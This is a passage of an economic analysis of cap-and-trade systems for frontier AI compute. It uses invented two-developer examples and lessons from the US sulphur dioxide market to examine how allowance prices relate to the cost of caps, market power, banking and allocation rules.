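Both of those dollar figures depend on an analyst's guess about what the displaced compute was worth. If a government limited compute and let developers trade the right to use it, the developers' bids would put a price on compute.

Under such a system, known as cap and trade, a regulator caps the total compute that a group of developers may use for a regulated purpose, say over a year. It issues allowances that add up to the cap, each of which permits one accelerator-hour. At the end of the year, every developer must hold an allowance for each accelerator-hour it used, or pay a heavy penalty. A developer that needs more allowances can buy them from one that needs fewer. The EU, China, California and South Korea already limit carbon emissions this way, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar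 system for AI.

### What the price measures

Suppose a developer uses k hours of regulated compute and receives a allowances free. If V(k) is the value it gets from those hours, r the rental price of an hour and p the price of an allowance, it tries to maximise

V(k) − rk − p(k − a)

The last term is what it spends on extra allowances, or earns from selling spare ones. One more hour brings in V′(k), the marginal value of compute, and costs r + p. The developer keeps adding hours until the two are equal:

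V′(k) − r = p

Free allowances do not affect this condition, because using one still costs the developer the price p at which it could have sold it. Elmendorf (2009), then director of the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), similarly told the Senate that giving allowances to firms is generally equivalent to auctioning them and giving the same firms the proceeds.

If the regulator withdraws one allowance, some developer has to give up an hour of compute that was worth more than its rent by the allowance price, p. That price is therefore the private marginal cost of tightening the cap by one unit. It is the cap's shadow price, which we can observe because allowances are traded. If the cap is higher than what developers would use anyway, the price is zero.

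Bornstein and Bedi reach the same condition in a more specific model, where each extra unit of compute reduces a system's errors by less than the last. In a simple version, V(k) is −1/k and the developer uses 1/√(r + p) units. If r is 0.01, it uses 10 units without a cap and 7.1 units when the allowance price p is 0.01. If it received free allowances for 10 units, it would sell the 2.9 it didn't use and end up better off than without the cap.

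If all developers were identical and each had allowances for 10 units of compute, they would all want to sell, none would want to buy, and the price would fall to zero. Bornstein and Bedi take the price as given, so their model predicts how one developer responds to a price but doesn't determine the price.

### Two developers under one cap

Calculating the price of an allowance requires knowing the cap and every developer's demand for compute. In this invented example, after paying the rent, one more hour of compute is worth 6 − 0.01k dollars to developer A and 4 − 0.01k dollars to developer B, where k is the number of hours that developer uses, in millions. Without a cap, each developer adds hours until the next one is worth no more than its rent, so A uses 600 million hours and B uses 400 million.

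A regulator then caps the total at 800 million. At a price of p, A wants 600 − 100p and B wants 400 − 100p, so

(600 − 100p) + (400 − 100p) = 800

The allowance price is $1 per hour. A uses 500 million hours and B uses 300 million, so each has given up 100 million. Those hours were worth between almost nothing and $1 more than their rent, so each developer loses ½ × 100 million × $1 = $50 million, the area of a triangle on a graph of marginal value. The cap costs $100 million in total.

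Multiplying the price by all 800 million allowances gives $800 million. That is the market value of the allowances, not the cost of the cap, because A and B still use those hours. Multiplying the price by the 200 million hours given up gives $200 million, which is closer but still twice the cost, because it counts every lost hour at the value of the last one given up.

| Cap (million hours) | Allowance price | A uses | B uses | Cost of the cap | Market value of allowances |
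|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0 | 600 | 400 | $0 | $0 |
| 900 | $0.50 | 550 | 350 | $25m | $450m |
| 800 | $1.00 | 500 | 300 | $100m | $800m |
| 600 | $2.00 | 400 | 200 | $400m | $1,200m |
| 400 | $3.00 | 300 | 100 | $900m | $1,200m |

The market value is the same in the last two rows, although the tighter cap costs more than twice as much. The price does track the marginal cost. Lowering the cap from 800 to 799 million hours costs almost exactly $1 million more. A regulator that tightened the cap slowly could add up the prices along the way to get the total cost, but only if demand for compute stayed the same, which is unlikely in this industry.

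Trading produces a single price. If the regulator gave each developer 400 million allowances and banned trading, another hour would be worth $2 to A and nothing to B. With trading, A buys 100 million allowances from B for $100 million. Compared with having no cap, A ends up $150 million worse off and B $50 million better off, so together they still lose $100 million.

The gap between market value and cost can be large. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Estimated Costs to Households From the Cap-and-Trade Provisions of H.R. 2454* (2009) examines a bill to cap US greenhouse gas emissions. It estimates that the allowances would have a market value of $91.4 billion in 2020, but that the net cost to the US economy would be $21.9 billion. Only $4.9 billion of that is the resource cost of reducing emissions, for instance by switching from coal to gas. Most of the rest is money sent abroad.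 Households would pay for the allowances through higher prices, but get most of the money back through rebates, lower energy bills and returns on their investments.

### Restricted compute is not safety work

The $1 price in the example is the marginal cost of one safety measure, the cap. It doesn't include testing, monitoring or protecting model weights, which would cost money even if allowances were free and plentiful.

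The allowance price does help to value the compute used in safety work. If safety tests fall under the cap, each hour of testing needs an allowance, so it costs the rent plus the allowance price (r + p). At a hypothetical rent of $3 and allowance price of $1, a million hours of tests cost $4 million. If the regulator exempts safety tests, they cost $3 million, provided the developer can rent the hours. Neither figure includes staff, delay or wrongly refused requests.

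The allowance price also does not measure how much the cap improves safety, which depends on where the compute goes. In Gan's model, moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to customers lowers the hazard by about 0.008 (0.041 − 0.033), a fifth of the reduction from moving it to safety research. The allowance price could be the same in both cases.

To convert the price into the cost of reducing risk, an analyst needs an estimate of the risk per hour. If a million fewer hours lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points (an invented figure), a price of $1 per hour would imply a marginal cost of $1 billion per percentage point. The analyst can observe the price but would have to judge the risk, and others would probably dispute that judgment.

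What the price measures also depends on what an allowance permits. Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help smaller companies, so they would cap compute used to serve customers but not compute used for training. The price of their allowances would reflect the value of serving customers and reveal little about the cost of slowing capability research. They also measure allowances in power. A developer whose chips do twice as many operations per watt would get twice as much compute from each allowance, so the cost per operation would differ between companies even at the same allowance price.

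A permit to build compute differs from an allowance to use it because the permit covers a chip's whole working life. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that countries in this scenario cap the production of compute and robots and sell tradable permits to the highest bidder. The paper compares the permits to a tax on capital. If a permit cost $14,000 and the chip ran for 28,000 hours (both figures invented), the permit would add $0.50 to the cost of each hour, ignoring interest. Its price would also depend on how scarce buyers expected compute to be years later. The same is true to a lesser extent of allowances for use if developers can save them for later years, as Bornstein and Bedi propose.

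All of these prices differ from the price of compute. Rental indexes and futures would help an analyst estimate r, but they don't include a separate price for permission to use the compute.

### Risk-weighted permits

A regulator could connect the allowance price to safety work by requiring fewer allowances from safer developers. Christoph proposes this in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. The regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute for them. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier for each developer. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 allowances for every 100 units of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules.

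If s is the developer's safety spending and m(s) its multiplier, the developer now maximises

V(k) − rk − s − p(m(s)k − a)

and it increases safety spending until

−m′(s) × k × p = 1

The left side is what one more dollar of safety spending saves in permits, so the developer stops when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. Suppose that A uses 500 million hours, the permit price is $1 and A can buy safeguards in steps of $20 million (the multipliers are invented):

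| Safety spending | Multiplier after this step | Permits saved by this step | Money saved at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $20m | 0.90 | 50 million | $50m |
| Second $20m | 0.83 | 35 million | $35m |
| Third $20m | 0.79 | 20 million | $20m |
| Fourth $20m | 0.77 | 10 million | $10m |

At this price, A would take the first two steps, break even on the third and skip the fourth.

But the price would not stay at $1, because A's safeguards reduce the demand for permits. Suppose the regulator issues 800 million permits and B's multiplier stays at 1. A then takes two steps, and the permit price settles at $0.58. A stops there because a third step would save it only about $13 million. A uses 552 million hours and B uses 342 million, for a total of 894 million, compared with 800 million under the plain cap.

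If the multiplier is accurate, those 894 million hours carry no more risk than the original 800 million, and the rule costs less. The lost compute costs $28 million and the safeguards $40 million, for a total of $68 million instead of $100 million. If the evaluators were wrong and the safeguards do nothing, the regulator has allowed 94 million additional risky hours. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and would use permits alongside evaluations and other rules.

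Outsiders could use this price to estimate the cost of safety work. At $0.58, lowering A's multiplier by another 0.01 would save A about $3.2 million. Since A stopped after two steps, the next 0.01 reduction would presumably cost more than that, and the last one cost less. In the example, they cost $5 million and $2.9 million. However, the estimate is in units of the regulator's risk score, so its accuracy depends on how well that score measures risk.

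*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) shows how hard such a score is to design. It proposes a measure modelled on the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The measure multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how far it can reach into other systems. The second factor has a minimum for very capable models, so that a frontier model in an isolated environment does not count as harmless.

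The autonomy factor is measured relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If one developer released a new most autonomous model, every other developer's score would fall even though none of them had become safer. If permits were based on this measure, those other developers would need fewer permits without spending anything on safety, and an analyst could mistake the lower demand for a fall in the cost of safeguards.

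### Allowances, regulatory credits and cloud credits

People use "credits" for several things that have little in common with allowances.

| Instrument | What the holder has | What limits the total | What its price or face value measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allowance | Permission to use one unit of compute | The regulator's cap | The marginal value of restricted compute |
| Regulatory credit | Proof of doing better than a required standard | Nothing; better performance creates more credits | The marginal cost of meeting the standard |
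| Cloud credit | A prepaid voucher for computing services | The provider's generosity and capacity | The list price of the services |

Bornstein and Bedi explain that in a regulatory credit programme, companies earn credits for staying below a baseline, and companies above it have to buy them. Suppose a safety standard allows 10 harmful answers per million requests. Developer C handles a billion requests, so it is allowed 10,000 harmful answers. It gives 6,000 and earns 4,000 credits. Developer D handles half a billion requests, so it is allowed 5,000. It gives 9,000 and has to buy 4,000 credits.

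If a credit costs $500 (all these numbers are invented), both developers have reason to prevent more harmful answers until the next one would cost $500 to prevent. The price of a credit therefore measures the marginal cost of safety work more directly than the price of a compute allowance does. But credits work only for failures common enough to count, not for a catastrophe that has never happened. They also don't limit total harm. If both developers' traffic doubled, the number of harmful answers could double from 15,000 to 30,000 and both would still comply.

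Multiplying a credit's price by the number sold overstates the cost here too. Under the 2009 climate bill, firms outside the cap could earn "offset credits" by cutting emissions or storing carbon, mostly through changes in farming and forestry. The Congressional Budget Office expected companies to spend $5.5 billion on domestic offset credits that cost about $2.7 billion to produce. The rest would be a transfer to the sellers.

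Cloud credits aren't tied to any rule, and their face value can exceed what they cost the developer. If a developer gives a safety researcher $100,000 in credits for using its models, it might record $100,000 of safety spending. At Anthropic's average of $6.80 in revenue per dollar of serving compute, $100,000 of paid use takes about $15,000 of compute. If the hardware would otherwise have been idle, the cost is mainly electricity, perhaps a few thousand dollars. If the researcher displaces customers who would have paid list price, the cost is close to $100,000. Any credits that expire unused lower the cost in each case.

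Face value is also a poor measure of what the researcher gains. She usually can't sell the credits, and she might rather have $40,000 in cash to hire an assistant. If she would have bought $20,000 of the same services anyway, the credits increase her use of them by at most $80,000, and she may spend the $20,000 she saves on something unrelated. Face value can also understate the cost of the whole project, because it leaves out the researcher's time and any help from the developer's engineers. If the developer and the researcher's institute both report the $100,000 as their own contribution, a survey of safety spending will count it twice.

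### No allowance market exists yet

Markets in compute allowances for frontier AI have been proposed, but none appears to exist. The compute thresholds in existing laws do not limit the industry's total compute, so developers have no allowances to trade. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces these thresholds to a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked.

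Developers could not easily set up a cap by themselves either. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis of proposals to slow capability development, warns that US antitrust law may treat such agreements as attempts by competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions protect developers only partially, so the firm considers government involvement important.

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working example, a market inside Google where teams bid for several hundred thousand AI chips used in training. Software sets a new price for each type of chip about once a minute, and the price drops to zero when there are enough chips for everyone. For one popular type, an average of 93 percent of chips were in use in this market, compared with 75 percent in a conventional pool of similar size.

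Google's system shows that a company can price scarce compute continuously. But teams bid with internal credits that managers create for them, not with money. A safety team with few credits has to bid low no matter how valuable its work is, so the price partly reflects the managers' priorities.

Some teams don't face the full price of compute. When a business unit owns some of its chips and gets the rest from the shared market, Google averages the cost over all of them. If the unit owns 60 chips and buys 40 at 1 credit each, its teams pay 0.4 credits per chip. They may then run work worth only 0.4 credits on chips that another unit values at 1. An allowance price measures marginal cost only if whoever decides how to use the compute faces the full price of each additional chip.

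Until a market exists, an analyst has to predict the allowance price from estimates of what compute is worth to each developer. Small errors in those estimates can greatly change the predicted price and cost. In the two-developer example, suppose A's marginal value is 7 − 0.01k instead of 6 − 0.01k. Under the same cap of 800 million hours, the price rises from $1 to $1.50, and the cost of the cap more than doubles, from $100 million to $225 million.

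## What must be true for the allowance price to be a good proxy?

Forecasters have made large errors in predicting the price of even a much simpler commodity than compute. The US Acid Rain Program capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, starting in 1995 with 263 of the dirtiest generating units, and let their owners trade allowances to emit one ton each. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009), early projections put the price at $250 to $500 for the first five years and $500 to $1,000 after that. The actual price was mostly $100 to $200 in the first five years and generally stayed below $200 until late 2003.

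A low allowance price can mean that complying with a cap is cheap or that something has pushed the price below the cost of complying, and both happened with sulphur.

### Why sulphur allowances were cheap

In *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, Montero and Ellerman (1998) examined a detailed 1993 forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body. The forecast price was $273, while the average price in 1995 and 1996 was $105. When Montero and Ellerman put what the forecasters had missed into a model of the market, it gave a price of $106.

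Cheap coal accounted for 60 percent of the gap. Deregulation had cut the cost of moving low-sulphur coal by rail from Wyoming to the Midwest, so many plants switched to it for reasons largely unrelated to the programme. Ellerman and Montero had found earlier, in *Why are allowance prices so low?*, that this left less sulphur to remove. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) attribute about a third of the early emission cuts to railway deregulation in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*. This part of the gap came from an error in the forecast's baseline, not in the price.

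Another 27 percent came from investments that companies could not undo. Many had installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust, because they expected much higher allowance prices. When prices turned out low, they kept the scrubbers running because that still cost less than buying allowances. This left more allowances for everyone else and pushed the price down further. The remaining 13 percent came from plants that joined the programme early by choice and from heavier use of plants with scrubbers.

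The sunk investments made the price a poor measure of cost. Companies cut emissions by 3.9 million tons in 1995 at an average of $187 per ton, or $726 million in total. Multiplying those tons by the $105 price gives only $408 million. Although the same calculation gave twice the true cost in the invented example of developers A and B under a compute cap, an analyst can't assume that it always overestimates.

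### The assumptions and their biases

In that example, the allowance price of $1 equalled the marginal cost of tightening the cap of 800 million accelerator-hours. The two are equal only under certain assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The cap is below what developers would use anyway | The regulator issues too many allowances | The price is zero, which understates the cost of any cap tight enough to matter |
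| No trader can move the price | One developer buys or sells a large share | Too low with a large buyer, too high with a large seller |
| Trading costs little | Brokers, lawyers or official approval add a fee | The price can err either way, and it leaves out the fees |
| Every hour of compute is alike | Some chips do more per hour than the analyst assumes | Overstates the cost per operation |
| The regulator sees all use | Developers hide some hours | Too low |
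| No compute escapes the cap | Work moves abroad or below a size threshold | Too low |
| The price can move freely | The regulator sets a ceiling or a floor | Too low at a ceiling, too high at a floor |
| Traders expect the rules to stay the same | They expect a tighter cap, or its repeal | Too high before an expected tightening, too low before an expected repeal |

The EU's carbon market did not meet the first assumption. Christoph recounts that regulators issued too many permits at the start and the price crashed, after which they tightened the cap. The price fell because companies needed few further cuts to comply, not because cutting emissions had suddenly become cheap.

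Small gaps in monitoring can distort the price a lot. Dean and Larsen thought compute auditors could limit errors to about 6 percent. If A and B hid 6 percent of the cap, or 48 million hours, the allowance price would fall from $1 to $0.76. The sulphur programme had much less trouble with monitoring gaps. Schmalensee and Stavins report that it combined continuous monitoring with a fine of $2,000 per excess ton, and that compliance was close to 100 percent.

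Access to unregulated compute would limit the allowance price. If A and B could use a foreign data centre for $0.40 an hour more than at home (an invented figure), neither would pay more than $0.40 for an allowance. They would move 120 million hours abroad, and the low price would reflect how easily they could avoid the cap. Voluntary entry can also loosen a cap. In the sulphur programme, plants whose emissions had already fallen gained the most by joining early, because they received allowances based on their older, higher emissions. Montero and Ellerman estimated the surplus at 247,000 allowances in 1995.

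Trading fees can raise the cost of the cap without changing the allowance price. Suppose the regulator gives A and B 400 million allowances each, and that buyer and seller each pay a fee of $0.20 per allowance. The price stays at $1, but A buys only 80 million allowances instead of 100 million. The cap now costs $136 million instead of $100 million. Fees account for $32 million of the increase, and the other $4 million is the loss from B using compute that A needed more.

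To hold the price at a ceiling of $0.80, the regulator would have to sell 40 million more allowances. The price would still be accurate for the 840 million hours that developers use, but it would understate the cost of the announced cap.

### Banking and expected scarcity

Most allowance markets let companies bank allowances, which means saving them for later years. A saved allowance is an investment, so its price today depends on what people expect it to fetch later:

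price today = expected future price ÷ (1 + d)^T

where T is the number of years until the allowance becomes scarcer and d is the yearly return that its holder wants. If the price is lower than this, companies buy allowances to save until it rises. If it is higher, they sell what they have saved.

Suppose developers expect a tighter cap to raise the allowance price to $3 in five years, even after they have saved some allowances, and they want a 10 percent annual return (these numbers are all invented). Today's price is then $1.86 instead of $1, and developers use 628 million hours this year and save 172 million allowances. The price still equals the value of one more hour today, but it is well above the marginal cost of this year's cap on its own. If people come to expect a one-in-four chance of repeal, which would make allowances worthless, the price drops to $1.40 even though compute is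 just as useful.

Bohi and Burtraw (1997) found in *SO2 Allowance Trading* that the early price of sulphur allowances was low partly because companies had postponed the most expensive investments. Discounting the cost of those investments gave a price close to the actual one.

Later, expectations moved the sulphur price much more than changes in technology did. In late 2003, EPA proposed a far stricter cap from 2010, and companies could carry saved allowances into the new programme. The price briefly reached about $1,600 in December 2005, partly because hurricanes threatened gas supplies and cautious power companies held on to their allowances. Several consultants thought $800 to $1,000 was right. In July 2008, a court struck down the new rule, and the price fell from $315 to $115 that day, although the cost of removing sulphur had not fallen by nearly two-thirds overnight. Later rules restricted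 trading between states, and at the 2012 auction an allowance sold for $0.56.

A new compute market would probably have the same problem from its first day, because traders would have to guess how long the cap would last and how fast it would tighten.

### When one developer can move the price

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market with one large company and many small ones that take the price as given. The large company knows that its own trades change the price. In the notation used for compute, it chooses its hours so that

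V′(k) − r = p + (k − a) × p′

where V′(k) − r is again the value of another hour after rent, k − a is the number of allowances it buys, and p′ is the rise in price when it keeps or buys one more. If the company is a buyer, each extra allowance makes all its other purchases more expensive, so it buys too few and the price stays low. If it is a seller, each extra sale lowers the price of everything else it sells, so it holds some allowances back and the price stays high.

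To see how large the effect can be, let A be the large company and replace B with a group of small developers that together have the same demand. The cap is still 800 million hours, and all the numbers are invented:

| A's free allowances (million) | A uses | Small developers use | Price | Value of another hour to A | Cost of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 400 | $0 | $2.00 | $200m |
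| 350 | 450 | 350 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $125m |
| 500 | 500 | 300 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $100m |
| 650 | 550 | 250 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $125m |
| 800 | 600 | 200 | $2.00 | $0 | $200m |

The price can be anywhere from $0 to $2 under the same cap. It is accurate only in the middle row, where A receives exactly what it would use in a competitive market and has no reason to trade. The cap costs $200 million in both the top and the bottom row, so a low price does not mean the cap is cheap.

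When companies can save permits for later use, a large seller is more of a concern than a large buyer. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) gives a numerical example in which a company that holds all the saved permits raises the initial price by 55 percent. A large buyer that holds none of them can lower it by only about 4 percent, because the other companies expect the price to recover and refuse to sell cheaply.

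A developer might also hold allowances back to hurt its rivals. Montero reviews models in which a company restricts its permit sales to raise its competitors' costs. In his own example, the large company traded the same number of permits as it would have in a competitive market, but the permit price was higher, so trading volume alone would not have revealed the problem.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. Four companies received 43 percent of the sulphur allowances for 1995 to 1999, but the two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that they manipulated the price. In southern California's nitrogen oxide market, nearly a quarter of the permits went to plants that sold electricity. One study concluded that their owners used high permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify higher bids in the electricity market, which would have given them a reason to want expensive permits.

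The allowance price seems more likely to be distorted in frontier AI than in the sulphur market, because AI has few developers and they compete directly. There may be no large group of small traders to keep the price competitive, and Montero finds that the theory is weak for markets with only a few large traders. A developer might also buy an allowance just to keep a rival from training its next model, which would push the price above what the compute itself is worth.

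Auctions do not automatically solve this, since a large bidder can bid low to make its allowances cheaper. Montero has proposed a sealed auction with rebates, in which each company's final payment equals what its allowances would have been worth to the other bidders. Each company then does best by bidding its true value, so an analyst with access to the bids could use them to find each developer's marginal value of compute.

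### Better algorithms

A ton of sulphur dioxide is the same every year, but a developer can do more with an hour of compute as algorithms improve. The Institute for Law & AI warns that such improvements could greatly reduce the compute needed to train an advanced model. It also describes training compute as an imprecise indicator of harm, and wants compute thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny, with a way to update them.

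For the allowance price, better algorithms have two opposite effects. Each hour does more, which makes it more valuable, but developers also need fewer hours for the same work. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for what the compute produces. If that elasticity is constant and algorithms double what an hour can do, the value of the marginal hour changes by a factor of

2^(1 − 1/elasticity)

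Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rent is $3 and the allowance price is $1, so the marginal hour is worth $4. Suppose also that the rent and the cap stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, the hour becomes worth $5.66 and the allowance price rises to $2.66. With an elasticity of 1, nothing changes. With an elasticity of one half, the hour becomes worth $2, which is less than its rent, so the allowance price falls to zero. Developers' spending on compute is growing fast, which suggests that the price would more likely rise, though other things also drive that spending.

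The conversion from compute to risk also changes. In the earlier example, a million hours carried 0.001 percentage points of catastrophe risk, so a price of $1 per hour meant a cost of $1 billion per point. If risk depends on what the compute can achieve, a million hours now carry 0.002 points, and at the new price of $2.66 the cost is $1.33 billion per point. An analyst who kept the old conversion would report $2.66 billion, twice the correct figure.

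The regulator could try to hold risk constant by halving the cap to 400 million hours. Developers could then do as much as before, but the allowance price would rise from $1 to $5.

A price drop caused by innovation also means something different here than in a pollution market. When a better scrubber makes it cheaper to remove sulphur, the price of sulphur allowances falls, which is good news. The price of compute allowances can also fall when a better training algorithm lets a developer build an equally dangerous model with less compute, and that drop may be a warning sign.

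### How accurate were regulators' cost forecasts?

The sulphur forecasts were too high, which is common for forecasts of regulatory costs. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast costs of 28 rules with later studies of those rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

For rules from the EPA and the federal workplace-safety agency, forecasts of cost per unit, such as dollars per ton, were too high about as often as they were too low. Total costs came in below forecasts largely because the rules achieved less than planned. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, for example, companies spent far less than expected, mainly because many of them did not fully comply, so workers got less protection than planned.

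Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were the exception. An earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), covers 25 rules and counts a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within the forecast's error range or within 25 percent of the forecast. Agencies overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, and the data on the eighth were inconclusive.

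Agencies overestimated costs partly because they usually ignored technical progress and underestimated how much people would adapt. Officials once expected a limit on a chemical in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their practices and destroyed three. Agencies also tended to estimate the highest plausible cost instead of the average, and often didn't lower their estimates when they weakened a rule at the last minute.

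This comparison doesn't justify halving every cost estimate for AI safety. The sample is small, and economists may have been more inclined to study rules that used markets. The comparison also covers only direct costs, so it leaves out most losses from delay and from managers' lost time. The Future Society's estimate for the EU AI Act left out delay too, so it could easily be too low.

### From sulphur to compute

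Some of this experience should apply to compute. Developers will adapt to a cap in ways that forecasters miss, unrelated changes in technology will shift the baseline, and news about the rules will move the price. Analysts should be especially careful with prices from the first year or two. When a stricter programme for nitrogen oxides began in 2003, allowance prices rose from January to April and then fell back. The EPA attributes much of the rise to companies' uncertainty about the new requirements.

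Sunk spending will probably affect the price too, but it could raise it. Sulphur allowances were cheap partly because companies had already paid for equipment that reduced emissions, whereas AI developers have committed to pay for years of compute, which increases the demand for allowances. Suppose A and B must pay for 1,000 million hours whether they use them or not, and can't rent the unused ones to anyone else. At a hypothetical rent of $3, another hour under the 800 million cap is worth $4. The allowance price would normally be the $1 difference, but leaving the accelerators idle saves no rent, so the price is $4. That is a fair measure of the cost until the contracts run out, but it greatly overstates the cost after that.

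### Checking the price

Before relying on an allowance price, an analyst should compare it with an engineering estimate. Rent plus the allowance price should roughly equal the value of the least valuable hour developers still use. If the sum is $4 an hour but records show a developer turned away work worth $6 an hour (invented figures), something is probably holding the price down. A similar comparison would have revealed that companies were spending more per ton of sulphur than an allowance cost.

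Trading volume shows whether the price is based on many trades or only a few. The analyst should exclude transfers within a company, which can make the market look more active than it is, and take the price from wherever most trading happens. In the sulphur market, Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey found that EPA's auctions, which critics had concentrated on, had become a small part of a relatively efficient market and that the auctions' design flaws had no effect on actual prices. Low volume is not always a bad sign, since developers have little reason to trade if they already hold about as many allowances as they need.

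A check on concentration should cover holdings as well as trades. EPA found that four companies were involved in 70 percent of the sulphur trading between unrelated firms, but some of them were financial firms probably acting for many clients. In Hahn's model, the gap between what a large developer holds and what it would use in a competitive market matters more than the developer's size. A developer that keeps far more allowances than it uses may be saving them for a tighter cap or keeping them from its rivals, so the analyst should find out which.

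Rental prices help separate these explanations. If the value of compute stays the same, a $1 rise in rent should lower the allowance price by about $1. If both prices rise, compute has probably become more valuable. If the allowance price jumps on the day of a court ruling while rents stay flat, a change in expectations about the rules probably caused the jump. The analyst should then report prices from before and after the ruling separately.

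## How do allocation rules change the cost?

A regulator that sets a cap must also decide who starts with the allowances. If developers can trade allowances freely, this choice affects what each of them pays but not the total cost of the cap. If they can't trade, the starting allocation can double the total cost.

| Rule | How it works | Common objection |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | Developers buy every allowance from the government | They pay far more than the cap costs |
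| Past use | Free allowances in proportion to the compute used in a base year | New companies get nothing |
| Benchmark | Free allowances per unit of output, at the rate an efficient company needs | The regulator has to define a unit of output |
| Equal shares | Every developer gets the same number free | It ignores differences in size |
| Minimum shares | No allowances; each developer must give a set percentage of its own compute to certain uses | Developers have nothing to trade |

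### Who pays when developers can trade

Without a cap, developers A and B from the earlier invented example would use 600 million and 400 million accelerator-hours. The regulator caps their total at 800 million. For the benchmark, suppose A produces 55 percent of their combined output.

| Rule | Free allowances, A and B (million) | A's loss | B's loss | Government revenue | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
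| Auction | 0 and 0 | $550m | $350m | $800m | $100m |
| Past use | 480 and 320 | $70m | $30m | $0 | $100m |
| Benchmark | 440 and 360 | $110m | gains $10m | $0 | $100m |
| Equal shares | 400 and 400 | $150m | gains $50m | $0 | $100m |

In every row, A uses 500 million hours, B uses 300 million and an allowance costs $1. When the allowances are split equally, A buys 100 million of them from B for $100 million, which is a transfer. Under the auction, the two developers pay the government $800 million, also a transfer, on top of the $50 million that each loses by using less compute.

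The number of free allowances a developer receives affects its wealth but not how much compute it wants at a given price. Total demand at each price is therefore the same under every allocation rule, and so is the price at which demand equals the cap.

Economists call this the independence property. VoxEU's *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians* relates it to Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that, under certain conditions, efficiency doesn't depend on whether the law first gives a right to the polluter or to the people the pollution harms. The result for tradable permits comes from Montgomery (1972), *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. Montgomery started from a weakness in an earlier scheme by Kenneth Arrow, which needed a separate market for each pair of polluter and victim. With only one buyer and one seller in each market, nothing would force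 them to trade at a competitive price. A market in compute allowances would have more traders, but perhaps only a handful.

Because of independence, politicians can use free allowances to win over a developer that would otherwise oppose the cap, without making the cap more expensive overall. An auction instead raises money for the public. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that the governments in the *AI 2040* scenario pay the proceeds of their permit auctions to citizens as a dividend. A government could also use the money to cut taxes that discourage work, which would lower the cap's cost to the economy.

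The transfers can be large enough to prevent an agreement. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that the cap on robots will be the hardest part to negotiate. China would lose some of its lead in robots under a per-person limit, while the US would object to a limit based on the number each country already has.

### The cost without trading

A regulator might ban trading, for instance to stop one developer from buying up most of the allowances. Each developer then has to make do with its own allocation:

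| Rule | A uses (million hours) | B uses (million hours) | Value of another hour to A | Value of another hour to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 480 | 320 | $1.20 | $0.80 | $104m |
| Benchmark | 440 | 360 | $1.60 | $0.40 | $136m |
| Equal shares | 400 | 400 | $2.00 | $0 | $200m |

The values are net of rent, so they are the shadow prices of each developer's own limit. Allocation by past use cuts both developers' hours by 20 percent. A gives up 120 million hours and loses ½ × 120 million × $1.20 = $72 million, while B gives up 80 million hours and loses $32 million. With equal shares, A loses $200 million and B loses nothing, because it wanted only 400 million hours.

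If A receives x million hours fewer than the 500 million it would use with trading, the total cost in millions of dollars is

100 + 0.01x²

The proportional cut differs from the least-cost split by 20 million hours and wastes $4 million. Equal shares are off by five times as much and waste 25 times as much. Banning trade therefore adds little cost if the regulator gets the split roughly right.

Even a good split may be badly wrong a year later, though. If every hour became worth $1 more to A, the cost of the cap would rise to $225 million with trading, as shown earlier, and A would use 550 million hours. If A were stuck with 480 million hours, the cap would cost $274 million, and the waste would grow from $4 million to $49 million. Demand for compute changes quickly in this industry, so an allocation based on past use would need frequent revision.

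The cap's marginal cost doesn't reflect this waste. Under equal shares without trading, removing another million hours, half from each developer, costs A about $1 million and B almost nothing. The marginal cost is the same with trading, but the cap as a whole costs twice as much without it.

### When the split matters despite trading

When trading carries fees, the cost of the cap depends on how allowances are first divided. With the earlier fees of $0.20 each for buyer and seller, the cap costs $136 million if the developers start with equal shares. It costs $104 million if shares are based on past use. In that case the developers gain nothing by trading, because A's next hour is worth only $0.40 more than B's, which just covers the two fees. An auction that gives A 500 million allowances and B 300 million from the start would avoid both the fees and the loss from leaving hours with the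 developer that values them less.

Market power also makes the cost depend on the initial allocation, as in Hahn's model. If A can move the price, the same cap costs from $100 million to $200 million, depending on how many allowances A starts with.

Independence also requires that developers cannot earn more free allowances by using more compute. If they can, each hour also brings future allowances with a present value of g. The developer now adds hours until

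V′(k) − r = p − g

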